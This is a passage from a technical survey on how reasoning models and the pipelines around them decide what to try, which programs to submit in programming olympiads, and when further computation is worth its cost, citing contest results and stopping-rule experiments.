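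In the long chain, the model looks back after each failure and marks one step as a mistake. If it has marked a step n times, the step's score becomes

ℓ = ℓ₀ − ηn

where ℓ₀ is its original score and η is the strength of the update. Each mark divides the odds of taking that step again by e^η. Wolf and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the model then finds a solution with probability at least 1 − δ within

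LWm + (LW/(pη)) log(1/γ) + (1/p²) log(1/δ)

attempts. L is the maximum number of steps in an attempt and W is the maximum number of options at each step. The model has to find the first wrong step with probability at least p once it has made the same mistake m times. The original model must also give the correct next step a probability of at least γ. If the other quantities stay the same, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles this bound, whereas it squares the expected number of separate attempts.

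The speed-up comes from finding the first mistake. In the make-24 puzzle with 4, 7, 8 and 8, no solution begins with 4 × 7 = 28. If the model marks that step as the mistake, it can skip every attempt that starts with it. If it marks only the last step of each failed attempt, it will keep returning to 28, 8, 8 and trying another ending.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that criticizing only late mistakes can be useless. Suppose a problem has 40 steps, every wrong path offers at least two options at each of the early steps, and the model marks only mistakes in the second half until it has eliminated them all. Its chance of getting the first step right then stays the same for about the first million attempts. Praise is also risky, since a model that makes a wrong step more likely because it looks right lowers its chance of solving the problem.

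The theorem assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has marked as wrong. Real models do, and Wolf and colleagues found that such loops accounted for many failed chains of thought. In another experiment, they inserted one error into arithmetic and algebra problems and asked a small model to find it. The model sometimes identified the exact step and sometimes pointed to a later one. They also stopped another small model at various points while it worked on AIME 2025 problems and measured how often it could still reach the right answer. Most self-corrections made little difference to its chances of doing so, some lowered them, and a few raised them a great deal.

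### Backtracking at equal compute

The Stream of Search comparison gave each model one attempt, but the model that wrote out its search could use far more text. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compares the two kinds of model at equal computation. One model learned from written depth-first searches. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many short attempts in the time the first took for one long search. This second model succeeded if any attempt was correct, which is a fair test in these games because solutions are easy to check.

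The model that made many short attempts did better at every budget in Countdown, but the backtracking model did better in Sudoku. The number of steps partly explains the difference. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps, so a lucky attempt is fairly likely, whereas the Sudoku boards had about 60 empty squares. If each step had an even chance of being right, one separate attempt in 8 would succeed with three steps, and about one in 10^18 with 60.

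Generating long text also takes a lot of computation. A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. One chain of 4,000 tokens needs about ten times as many comparisons as ten chains of 400 tokens each.

In Countdown, the backtracking model also tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the depth-first search it was trained on, while the solution-only model needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. Making the backtracking model larger didn't help, because it was already close to the limit set by the depth-first search, which solved only 57% of the puzzles. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped somewhat. Leaving the last step of each search out of the training text, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down, helped most and brought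 the model roughly level with the solution-only model.

Larger reasoning models can also do better with separate attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a vote among independent attempts with a series of attempts in which the model sees its earlier work. On AIME 2025 problems, the vote did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two models with 14 billion parameters. Each attempt was a full chain of thought, so this is evidence against repeated revision but not against backtracking within a chain.

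Reinforcement learning removed much of the backtracking model's disadvantage in Countdown. After GRPO training on the same puzzles as before, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at the largest budget, compared with its teacher's 57%, and its searches looked less like the teacher's. After the same training, the solution-only model solved more than 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones no longer helped much.

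## Hand-built pipelines and learned strategies in programming contests

Conventional programs solve mazes and Countdown puzzles easily, so a model that learns to solve them by searching is mainly of scientific interest. Programming contests are harder, and researchers have tried both hand-built and learned control on the same contest problems.

A contestant reads a problem description and writes a program, which a judge runs on hidden tests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, sets six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem's points are divided among several subtasks, such as the same question with smaller inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. A language model can write thousands of programs in the time available, so something has to choose which 50 to submit.

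### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode had an even tighter limit of 10 submissions per problem, although it generated up to a million programs for each one (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Contest problems come with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, and AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed these examples. This removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands.

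A second model then writes additional test inputs. Their correct outputs are unknown, but programs that give the same outputs for all of them probably do the same thing, so AlphaCode puts those programs in one cluster. It submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster, because correct programs tend to behave alike while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

With 100,000 programs per problem, clustering raised the share of validation problems solved from 28.2% to 31.8%. Increasing the number of programs to a million raised it to 34.2%. On about 10% of problems, no program passed even the examples, so no selection rule can help.

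### The o1-ioi pipeline

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate version that OpenAI built for IOI 2024. OpenAI started from o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, and trained it further on programming. The resulting system, o1-ioi, can compile and run its own code while it works on a problem, but people designed the procedure around it.

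The researchers first split each problem by hand, writing a version of the problem document for each subtask with the other subtasks removed. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It also wrote programs that generate random test inputs and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The pipeline kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, collected 256 inputs per subtask, and grouped the candidate programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.

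The pipeline then scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public examples. A cluster's score was the average score of its programs, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. Suppose the top two clusters score 0.80 and 0.70, and the penalty is 0.15. After one submission, the first cluster falls to 0.65, so the next submission comes from the second. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.

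The pipeline cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks. Once it had solved a subtask with small inputs, it also discarded any program for a larger version that gave different outputs on those inputs.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written much better programs than the pipeline selected, and the pipeline recovered only a little over a quarter of the difference between 50 random submissions and 10,000.

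A simple rule can provide much of the benefit of selection. On Codeforces, a programming contest website with chess-style ratings, the extra training raised the rating from 1673 for o1 to 1807 for o1-ioi. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full pipeline raised it to 2214. Rejecting those programs therefore provided 285 of the 407 points that selection added.

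### o3 and its own tests

OpenAI later gave the same six IOI problems to o3, a successor trained with more reinforcement learning. This time, the model received each problem whole. For each one, it wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. The submissions scored 395.64, comfortably above the gold threshold.

During training, o3 learned a way of testing its programs that nobody had written for it. When an answer is hard to check, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares the two programs' outputs on small inputs. Suppose the problem is to find the largest sum of any run of adjacent numbers in a list of a million. The slow program adds up every possible run. A list of a million numbers has about 500 billion runs, far too many to add up during the contest, but a list of five has only 15. If the fast program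 returns 0 for a list of negative numbers and the slow one returns −1, the fast program has a bug.

This test is better than clustering in one respect, because the slow program provides an answer that is probably correct, whereas clustering shows only that two programs disagree. The method fails if o3 misinterprets the problem, because both programs will then contain the same error.

OpenAI concluded that such learned strategies had removed the need for o1-ioi's clustering and selection, and o3 did reach gold without them. But learned control may not have caused the 183-point improvement, since o3 also had more training and may have learned more about algorithms. A hand-written rule still chose o3's 50 submissions, and the contest's scoring then took the best result on each subtask.

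The Codeforces results, from an earlier version of o3, also depended on selection outside the model. That version reached a rating of 2724, which under the rating formula means it would finish ahead of the full o1-ioi system in about 95% of contests. According to the appendix of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 programs for each problem. On one problem, only 6 of them were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the system's first submission was correct.

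o3 scored higher at the IOI with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000, so better selection alone would probably not have closed the gap. o3's programs were better, and either its testing or its knowledge of algorithms could explain this.

### GenCluster

NVIDIA researchers Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) kept the outer loop hard-coded and tried to improve it. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, they applied their pipeline, GenCluster, to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The first stages resemble o1-ioi's. They generate 5,000 programs per subtask, run them on model-written test inputs, and cluster programs that behave alike.

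GenCluster then runs a tournament in which one program from each cluster plays ten matches against representatives of randomly chosen clusters. In each match, the language model reads the problem and both programs and picks the better program. The pipeline ranks the clusters by wins and submits programs from the top of the list. It scored 446.75 at IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438.3.

Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the same pool of programs. Because the model and its programs stay the same, these results isolate the effect of selection much better than the comparison of o1-ioi with o3 does.

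| How the pipeline chose its submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, representatives with the longest reasoning | 446.75 |

The best rule scored 169 points more than the worst. Starting with the largest clusters, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. Samadi and colleagues explain that models rarely write correct programs for problems this hard, so the largest clusters may well be wrong. The tournament did much better because it used the model's judgement of the code instead of counting programs. On all five benchmarks in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a model-based verifier also chose better than the alternatives tested.

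Choosing the longest reasoning helped within a cluster but gave the worst result when applied to the whole pool. Long reasoning can indicate careful work or confusion. OpenAI had used a similar rule for o3. Without a random selection for comparison, it's hard to tell whether the rule raised or lowered o3's score.

GenCluster used about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and about the same number to run the tournament. GenCluster scored well below the 533.29 that OpenAI reported for its system at the same olympiad. OpenAI did not disclose that system's method or how much computation it used.

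### GenCorrect and IOI 2026

GenCluster does not give its model the scores of its submissions, although human contestants see theirs. Another NVIDIA system, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), provides this feedback. It works on each subtask for up to 50 rounds. In each round, the model receives the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions and then writes 40 new programs. With this method, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 439.28 at IOI 2025, just enough for gold.

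*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCorrect, which needs fewer programs because the model makes more of the choices. GenCorrect runs five rounds per problem. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, a fixed rule selects ten, and the judge's scores for each subtask go into the next prompt.

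Earlier pipelines gave the model one subtask at a time, while GenCorrect shows it all of them and lets it choose. The prompt tells the model to pick one unfinished subtask, preferably the one with the most points still missing. If three subtasks are worth 10, 30 and 60 points and the best scores so far are 10, 12 and 0, that is the third, but the model may pick the second if it looks clearly easier. The model also decides whether to take ideas from earlier programs or start again, whereas o1-ioi and GenCluster started every program from scratch.

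People still set the number of rounds and programs, and fixed rules choose which earlier programs the model sees and which new ones to submit. The submission rule looks for variety. It starts with one program and repeatedly adds the candidate c that maximises

min_z [1 − sim(c, z)]

where z ranges over the programs already chosen and sim measures how much of their code overlaps. A candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to two chosen programs scores 0.1. One with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.5, so it goes first. The rule then groups the other programs around these choices and takes one from each group, based on superficial features such as length and whether the program compiles. Unlike GenCluster, it makes little attempt to work out which program is right, since the judge will score all ten.

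For all of IOI 2025, GenCorrect needs at most 6,000 programs, compared with 195,000 for GenCluster. GenCorrect's larger model, Ultra-CC, scored 343.9 after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. The much smaller Nano-CC scored higher after the first round, at 360.6, but lower after the fifth, at 468.2.

Feedback may account for only part of this improvement, because the number of submissions per problem also rises from 10 to 50 between the first round and the fifth, and the number of programs from 200 to 1,000. Measuring the effect of feedback alone would require running the same five rounds without showing the model any scores or earlier programs. Ultra-CC would have scored 505 if it could have submitted all 200 independently written programs, so the first round already left many points unclaimed. The models had also trained on examples of improving an earlier solution, so GenCorrect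 relies on a learned skill as well as a fixed loop.

Ficek and colleagues ran a competition version during IOI 2026 in August, before the problems became public. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, but they kept to the contestants' time and submission limits and did not use the internet. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had beaten the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The system used up to 760 GPUs, so it and the contestants did not have equal resources.

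For this version, the team trained Ultra-CC on solutions from a better model. They then traded quality for quantity by compressing the model to run 3.7 times as fast, which lowered its average single-attempt score at IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The team also brought back a more elaborate selection procedure, with generated test inputs and a scoring script written by the model.

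It isn't clear that these additions to the last round helped. In five runs after the contest, the standard GenCorrect procedure averaged 521.72 on the same problems, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, a range that includes the competition score.

### Contests without a special harness

OpenAI left more of the selection to a model at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. A program had to pass every hidden test to count. Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI as saying that the company's system chose its submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them at the first attempt and the hardest at the ninth. The best human team solved 11, and a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

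GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI had replaced hand-written selection rules with a model's judgement. The word "bespoke" still matters, because some outer loop had to run the two models and bring their solutions together. The models could also compile and test their code. The statement does not give the number of solutions or the amount of computation. For comparison, GenCorrect's larger model solved an average of 9.6 of the same 12 problems and stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a plain pass or fail gives the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores do.

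OpenAI still used some control outside the model in July 2026, when its system played an exhibition match against the finalists of the AtCoder World Tour, a leading programming contest in Japan. The system solved all five problems, while no human finalist solved more than three. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model with a small harness for using more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

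By October 2026 the strongest models no longer needed a contest pipeline for IOI problems. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) leaderboard tests models inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The model can write and run its own tests, but it gets no scores from the judge and submits only one final program, so it has to decide for itself when the program is good enough. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on the problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems came out after these models finished training, so they can't have memorised those solutions.

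### Separating the model from its control

Both the model and the control around it can greatly change a score. In the GenCluster experiment, changing only the selection rule raised one model's score from 277 to 447 out of 600. On the Vals AI leaderboard, where only the model changes, scores range from 2.44% to 100%. But these models differ in what they know about algorithms and in how well they plan, test and decide when to stop, so even a fixed harness doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of learned control.

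A first step would be to fill in the missing results for o1-ioi and o3 at IOI 2024.

| 50 submissions chosen by | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 156 | not reported |
| Most computation | not reported | 395.64 |
| The o1-ioi pipeline | 213 | not reported |

Both models would need the same prompts and the same total computation, including any spent on judging programs. If o3 scored about 390 with randomly chosen programs and about 400 with the pipeline, outside selection would help it very little. If the pipeline raised its score to 480, the hand-built control would still be valuable, and o3's better result would come mostly from having better programs to choose from.

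The completed table still wouldn't show why o3 writes better programs. To find out, one could let both models compile their code and run the public examples, but not run tests of their own. If o3 lost most of its lead, the lead probably came from its learned testing. However, a model trained to rely on such tests might do unusually badly without them.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same problems with the same amount of computation. One copy would learn to plan its work, test it, and choose a final program. The other would learn only to write programs, and a fixed pipeline would test them and choose one. Running each copy with and without the pipeline would show how much the learned control adds and whether it still helps alongside the pipeline.

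Such an experiment would need many more than six problems. GenCorrect's five runs on IOI 2026 differed by as much as 50 points with the same model and procedure, which is enough to hide a modest effect. If the experiment used the strongest models, the problems would also have to be harder than the IOI's, because better control can't raise a score that is already 100%.

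## Deciding whether another step is worth its cost

In the Vals AI tests, a model had to decide for itself when its program was good enough to submit. Another test of the program might find a bug or only waste time. Researchers studied this choice long before language models faced it, by measuring a step's benefit and cost on the same scale.

### The value of computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose what to analyse by how much the analysis would improve its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed this into a general theory. In their definition, as given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from running it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all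 the computations involved. If no computation has a positive value, the system should stop and act.

Hay and colleagues express the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. Because the choices here are about reasoning, it is a meta-level decision process. A state is the list of results obtained so far. In each state, the system can run another computation, at a cost of c, or stop. When it stops, it picks the option that looks best and receives that option's value. A policy for choosing computations is therefore worth

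E[max_i μ_i − cN]

where N is the number of computations the system runs and μ_i is the expected value of option i, given the results at the time it stops.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy runs at most V/c computations on average, where c is the cost of one computation and V is the value of perfect information, or how much the system would gain on average from knowing every option's true value before choosing. A single run may still have no upper limit. In one of their examples, the best policy keeps sampling as long as favourable and unfavourable results cancel out, although very long runs are extremely unlikely.

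This analysis also exposes a mismatch between Monte Carlo tree search and the formula that UCT borrows from bandit problems, in which a gambler pays for every bad pull of a lever. Simulating a bad move does no more harm than simulating a good one, so UCT too rarely examines moves that look poor. It also has no rule for stopping, because its formula assumes that the pulls go on forever.

### Looking one step ahead

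Suppose a system has an answer that is right with probability 0.85, and the only alternative is right with probability 0.15. It can run independent checks, each of which favours the correct answer 80% of the time. A correct final answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

One check can't change the system's choice. If the check contradicts the answer, either the answer is right and the check is wrong, with probability 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, or the alternative is right and the check is correct, with probability 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The first is still more likely, so the system keeps its answer whatever the check shows, and running the check gains nothing to offset the compute it uses.

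With two checks, the choice can change.

| Result of two checks | Answer is right | Alternative is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the answer | 0.544 | 0.006 | Keep |
| One supports each | 0.272 | 0.048 | Keep |
| Both support the alternative | 0.034 | 0.096 | Switch |

Switching in the last case raises accuracy by 0.096 − 0.034 = 0.062, from 0.85 to 0.912. The second check can matter only if the first went against the answer, which happens 29% of the time, so the plan takes 1.29 checks on average. If each check costs 0.01, the plan's net gain is about 0.049.

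Hay and colleagues call a rule myopic if it considers only the next computation. They prove that whenever the myopic rule runs another computation, the best policy would too. But the myopic rule may stop too early, or never start, because changing a decision often takes several computations, none of which would be enough alone.

Despite this weakness, looking one step ahead can work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. But their program for the board game Othello, which used this assumption to choose search steps, soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, and theirs examined significantly fewer.

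A system can also learn a better estimate. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018), the published version of the paper that gives the definition above, presents a learning method that approximates the best choice of computations, which would take too long to calculate exactly. The method uses two limits on the true value of the information: the myopic value below and the value of perfect information above, which are 0 and 0.15 in the example.

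The example assumes that the checks are independent. A language model that rereads its own work may repeat the mistake it made the first time, in which case the second check adds less than 0.062. The system would also need all these probabilities in advance.

### Reasoning about reasoning

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues consider a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. More planning should lead to a better decision, but it uses power and gives the storm time to get closer. They prove that finding the ideal balance between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. That is a small increase by the standards of complexity theory, but solving the larger problem would still take the rover appreciably longer than just making the plan.

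The rover may also have to run the planner to the end to determine how much further planning would help. By then, it has already done the work it was deciding whether to do. It also needs information in advance about how the planner's answer will change with more time. Without that information, it has to learn this from experience, which is harder still.

The rover also has to divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan. That decision also takes time, so it seems to need a third level of reasoning, then a fourth, and so on without end. In the example of the checks, suppose working out the two-check plan costs 0.06. The plan gains only 0.049, so the system should have answered immediately. But it could find this out only by estimating the value of planning, and that estimate would have its own cost.

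The regress therefore has to end with something that is used without first checking whether its own computation is worthwhile, such as a formula, a time limit or a trained network that produces a score in one pass. Lin and colleagues use a formula that assumes the system will never plan again after the current step. The program recalculates the result at every step, so in practice it can plan for longer. In their experiments, this method did best on problems where good decisions about planning could make a large difference.

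*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) avoids the extra levels with a different fixed rule. Its procedure draws options at random, favouring those that earlier knowledge suggests are good, and accepts the first to pass a partly random test of quality. Someone still has to choose the number that controls how demanding the test is. The number of options the procedure examines doesn't depend on how many exist, as long as the proportion of good ones stays the same.

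In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian move the choice of when to stop reasoning to the design stage. They observe that working out how best to deliberate is often harder than the original problem, and propose looking for the best program for a given machine and range of tasks instead of the best deliberation for each decision. Such a program may stop too early or too late on a particular problem and still do better overall than any other program the machine could run.

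In philosophy, Lin (2014) points out that people do stop the regress of deciding how to decide at some point, and asks what makes it rational to stop there. One answer follows from Russell and Subramanian's view that the stopping rule needs no separate justification each time the program uses it, because it is part of a program that does well on average. Training a network to decide when to stop follows the same reasoning. Most of the computation happens during training, so each later decision requires little.

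### Charging for computation

Reinforcement learning can account for computation by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, did this with DQN, a standard learning program for Atari games. DQN normally makes 12 decisions per second. In their version, the program also chooses how long to repeat each action, up to eight times the usual period, and receives a fixed penalty for every decision. They set the penalty to the average reward that ordinary DQN earned per decision.

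The new version learned to make 3.6 decisions per second on average and scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 games. Its results ranged from a 487% improvement to a 30% loss. Both programs trained on 40 million decisions, so the new one had more playing time in each game. Orenstein and colleagues found that ordinary DQN gained little when they slowed it to a similar rate, so deciding less often explained little of the improvement. Repeating actions may help a program explore, so the higher scores don't necessarily come from a better use of computation, though making fewer decisions clearly saves computation.

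*DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much smaller unit of computation. The system plans movements for simulated robots by imagining the results of many possible actions. A network predicts each imagined step and can refine its prediction up to three times. A trained score estimates whether another refinement would noticeably reduce the error, and the network stops refining when the score is too low.

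A fixed depth of four updates did no better than a depth of one on any of five tasks. Learned stopping averaged between 1.00 and 1.26 updates, beat the best fixed depth on four tasks and equalled it on the fifth. The gains were small. The largest raised the success rate from 74.0% to 77.3%, a difference of about 5 episodes in 150. Jin and colleagues also reported results for the stopping threshold that did best in the tests, which favours the learned version.

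They also prove when another refinement is certain to be useless. In each round, the planner keeps the plans with the lowest estimated costs and discards the rest. Suppose the worst plan it keeps has a cost of 5.0 and the best one it discards has a cost of 5.6. If the refinement changes every cost by less than 0.3, every kept plan still has a lower cost than every discarded one. The predictions may become more accurate, but the next round starts from the same plans.

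### Budgets and penalties for language models

The simplest stopping rule for a language model is a limit on the number of tokens it may write. This caps the amount of computation, but it applies regardless of what the model is doing when it reaches the limit. In experiments reported in *SAT* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3 models failed 154 times on a set of mathematics benchmarks because they reached a limit of 16,384 tokens. Raising the limit reduces such failures but also lets the model write more on problems it will never solve. A program can instead estimate a token budget for each question and instruct the model to stay within it, but this requires estimating the question's difficulty before the model starts.

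A second approach is to train the model to write less. Gandhi and colleagues found higher accuracy in Countdown when they rewarded brevity, but Opedal and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy somewhat on ProofWriter. A length penalty applies to useful steps as well as wasted ones, so its effect depends on its size and on what the model would have written without it.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) bases the penalty on the value of computation. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, give the reward for a chain of thought z, written in response to question x with correct answer y, as

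log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − γ · l(z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain of thought raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. In the last term, l(z) is the number of tokens and γ is the penalty per token.

Suppose γ is 0.001. On a hard question, a chain of thought raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, so a 500-token chain earns a reward of 0.89 after a length penalty of 0.5. On an easy question, the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The gain is only 0.04, so the reward is negative if the chain is longer than about 41 tokens. Oh and Gobet report that models trained this way learned to write longer chains of thought for harder problems.

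The reward applies to the whole chain, so it avoids the error of looking only one step ahead. Two checks that help only in combination would still earn a reward. But a logarithm is an imperfect measure of how much a decision improves. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 leaves the model almost always wrong, yet it earns 2.30, more than raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Computing the reward also requires the correct answer, so on new questions the model has to rely on the habits it learned in training.

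### A controller for each step

Huang and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and add a controller, SAT, that adjusts the model's reasoning during generation. SAT is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and switches between them by fixed rules. Its four main states are normal, fast, slow and skip. In each state, SAT inserts a different tag into the model's text, such as an instruction to make the next step brief.

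A small network estimates the probability v that the latest step will lead to a correct solution, and the difficulty score is 1 − v. The controller changes from normal to fast if the recent scores are all below 0.2, and from normal to slow if they are all above 0.6. It leaves the fast or slow state only when the score passes the threshold by a further 0.1, which keeps it from switching back and forth. If the scores stay very high in the slow state, the controller changes to skip and encourages the model to finish.

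The scoring network has about 30 million parameters and learned from the scores of a 7-billion-parameter network. Its size matters because scoring, like matching in PRODIGY, takes time that can offset the time it saves. In a test with Qwen3-14B, the small scorer cut total running time by about 37%, while the extra time needed to run a 7-billion-parameter scorer cancelled out the savings.

Huang and colleagues compared SAT with three other approaches. DEER ends the reasoning when the model seems confident enough of its answer. CGRS makes the model less likely to write words that lead it to re-examine earlier steps. ThinkSwitcher is a router that reads the question and chooses a short or long chain of thought before the model starts. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per question for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K contains school-level problems, MATH500 is harder,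 and the AIME competitions are the hardest.

| Control | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit only | 89.9%, 532 | 92.8%, 3,537 | 50.0%, 12,662 | 30.0%, 11,028 |
| DEER | 90.6%, 917 | 89.8%, 2,143 | 49.2%, 9,839 | 36.7%, 7,257 |
| CGRS | not reported | 87.6%, 1,867 | 52.2%, 7,597 | not reported |
| ThinkSwitcher | 92.5%, 1,389 | 91.3%, 3,495 | 48.3%, 7,936 | 37.5%, 6,948 |
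| SAT | 89.3%, 385 | 92.8%, 2,237 | 56.7%, 7,978 | 36.7%, 9,715 |

The MATH500 results are the most informative because each AIME has only 30 problems. SAT's apparent gain of 6.7 points on AIME 2024 represents only two problems. On MATH500, SAT used 37% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, while DEER and CGRS saved slightly more but lost 3.0 and 5.2 points of accuracy. The router barely reduced token use on MATH500 and more than doubled it on GSM8K, but it saved the most on AIME 2025.

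Across nine models and five mathematics benchmarks, SAT reduced tokens by 25.1% on average and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. But accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 63.3% to 53.3% for QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Too much reasoning and too little

Researchers call unnecessarily long reasoning overthinking. One way to measure it is by how much of the text a controller can remove without making the answers worse. With SAT, Qwen3-4B used 845 tokens per GSM8K problem instead of 2,136, and its accuracy stayed at 95.1%. At least 60% of its usual reasoning was therefore unnecessary to reach that accuracy. Huang and colleagues analysed the savings on MATH500 with a larger model and found that most came from less re-examination of earlier steps.

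Stopping too soon, or underthinking, reduces accuracy. DEER lowered accuracy on MATH500 for all nine models, by 1.4 to 14.4 points. The smallest model lost the most, falling from 82.2% to 67.8%. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model has to find the probability that seven cards include at least one ace and at least one heart. DEER stopped at a confident but wrong first answer, and suppressing re-examination led to the same mistake. With SAT, the model kept its checks on the difficult step and found the correct answer.

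Confidence in the current answer is a poor guide to whether to continue. In the example of the checks, the system was already 85% sure of its answer, and two checks were still worth running. Wolf and colleagues found that a few self-corrections help a great deal, and a rule that removes self-corrections because they usually don't help will remove those too.

A model can also settle on an approach too early and then write at length. Oh and Gobet cite earlier work in which a poor initial approach reduced accuracy by nearly 20%, and later refinement seldom made up the loss. Counting tokens would not reveal this problem, because the model may have reasoned for long enough while using the wrong approach.

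The token limit makes it harder to measure either problem. SAT reduced the number of Qwen3 failures caused by the limit from 154 to 116, so some of its gain in accuracy came from finishing in time. With a higher limit, ordinary reasoning might have solved some of the same problems, which might have reduced SAT's advantage in accuracy. But longer reasoning can also lower accuracy.

SAT was also much better at shortening successful reasoning than at ending failed attempts early. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B, it saved 24.3% of the tokens on problems the model solved but only 5.2% on those it got wrong. Of the 12 failures, 10 ran to the limit. The skip state was meant to end such attempts, but it's hard to tell a hopeless attempt from one that needs more time.

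### Effort settings in current products

In the main commercial models of late 2026, the user and the model share these decisions. Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five settings for Claude, from low to max. Most models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The page calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low setting, the model still reasons about difficult problems, but it reasons less and makes fewer tool calls than it would at a higher setting.

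The effort setting resembles the theory's cost c. Choosing low effort in effect raises c for each token, and the model judges whether another step is worth it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking* page, Claude may skip its reasoning on simple questions at medium effort, and at low effort it skips it on simple tasks where speed matters most.

Earlier Claude models let developers set an explicit budget for reasoning. Anthropic's *Migration guide* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests containing such a budget, and that the model decides when and how much to think. Developers can still set a hard limit on the combined length of the reasoning and the reply.

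OpenAI uses a similar system, with effort settings that run from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Within a setting, the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none", so a developer can't turn its reasoning off. OpenAI's *Model guidance* gives "medium" as the default for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. A separate "pro" mode does more work on each request, whatever the effort setting, and costs more.

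OpenAI's hard limit protects against runaway costs, but it is a bad way to get a short answer. If the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the user pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. A question may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, so OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 for reasoning and output at first.

A router would act before any of this, sending each question to a suitable model or setting. In both companies' APIs, the developer names the model in the request, so any routing between an expensive model and a cheap one happens in the developer's own software. That software can use a model to choose, and Anthropic lists routing among the uses of Haiku 5.5. The same question of cost arises when a system can call additional models instead of extending one chain of thought.

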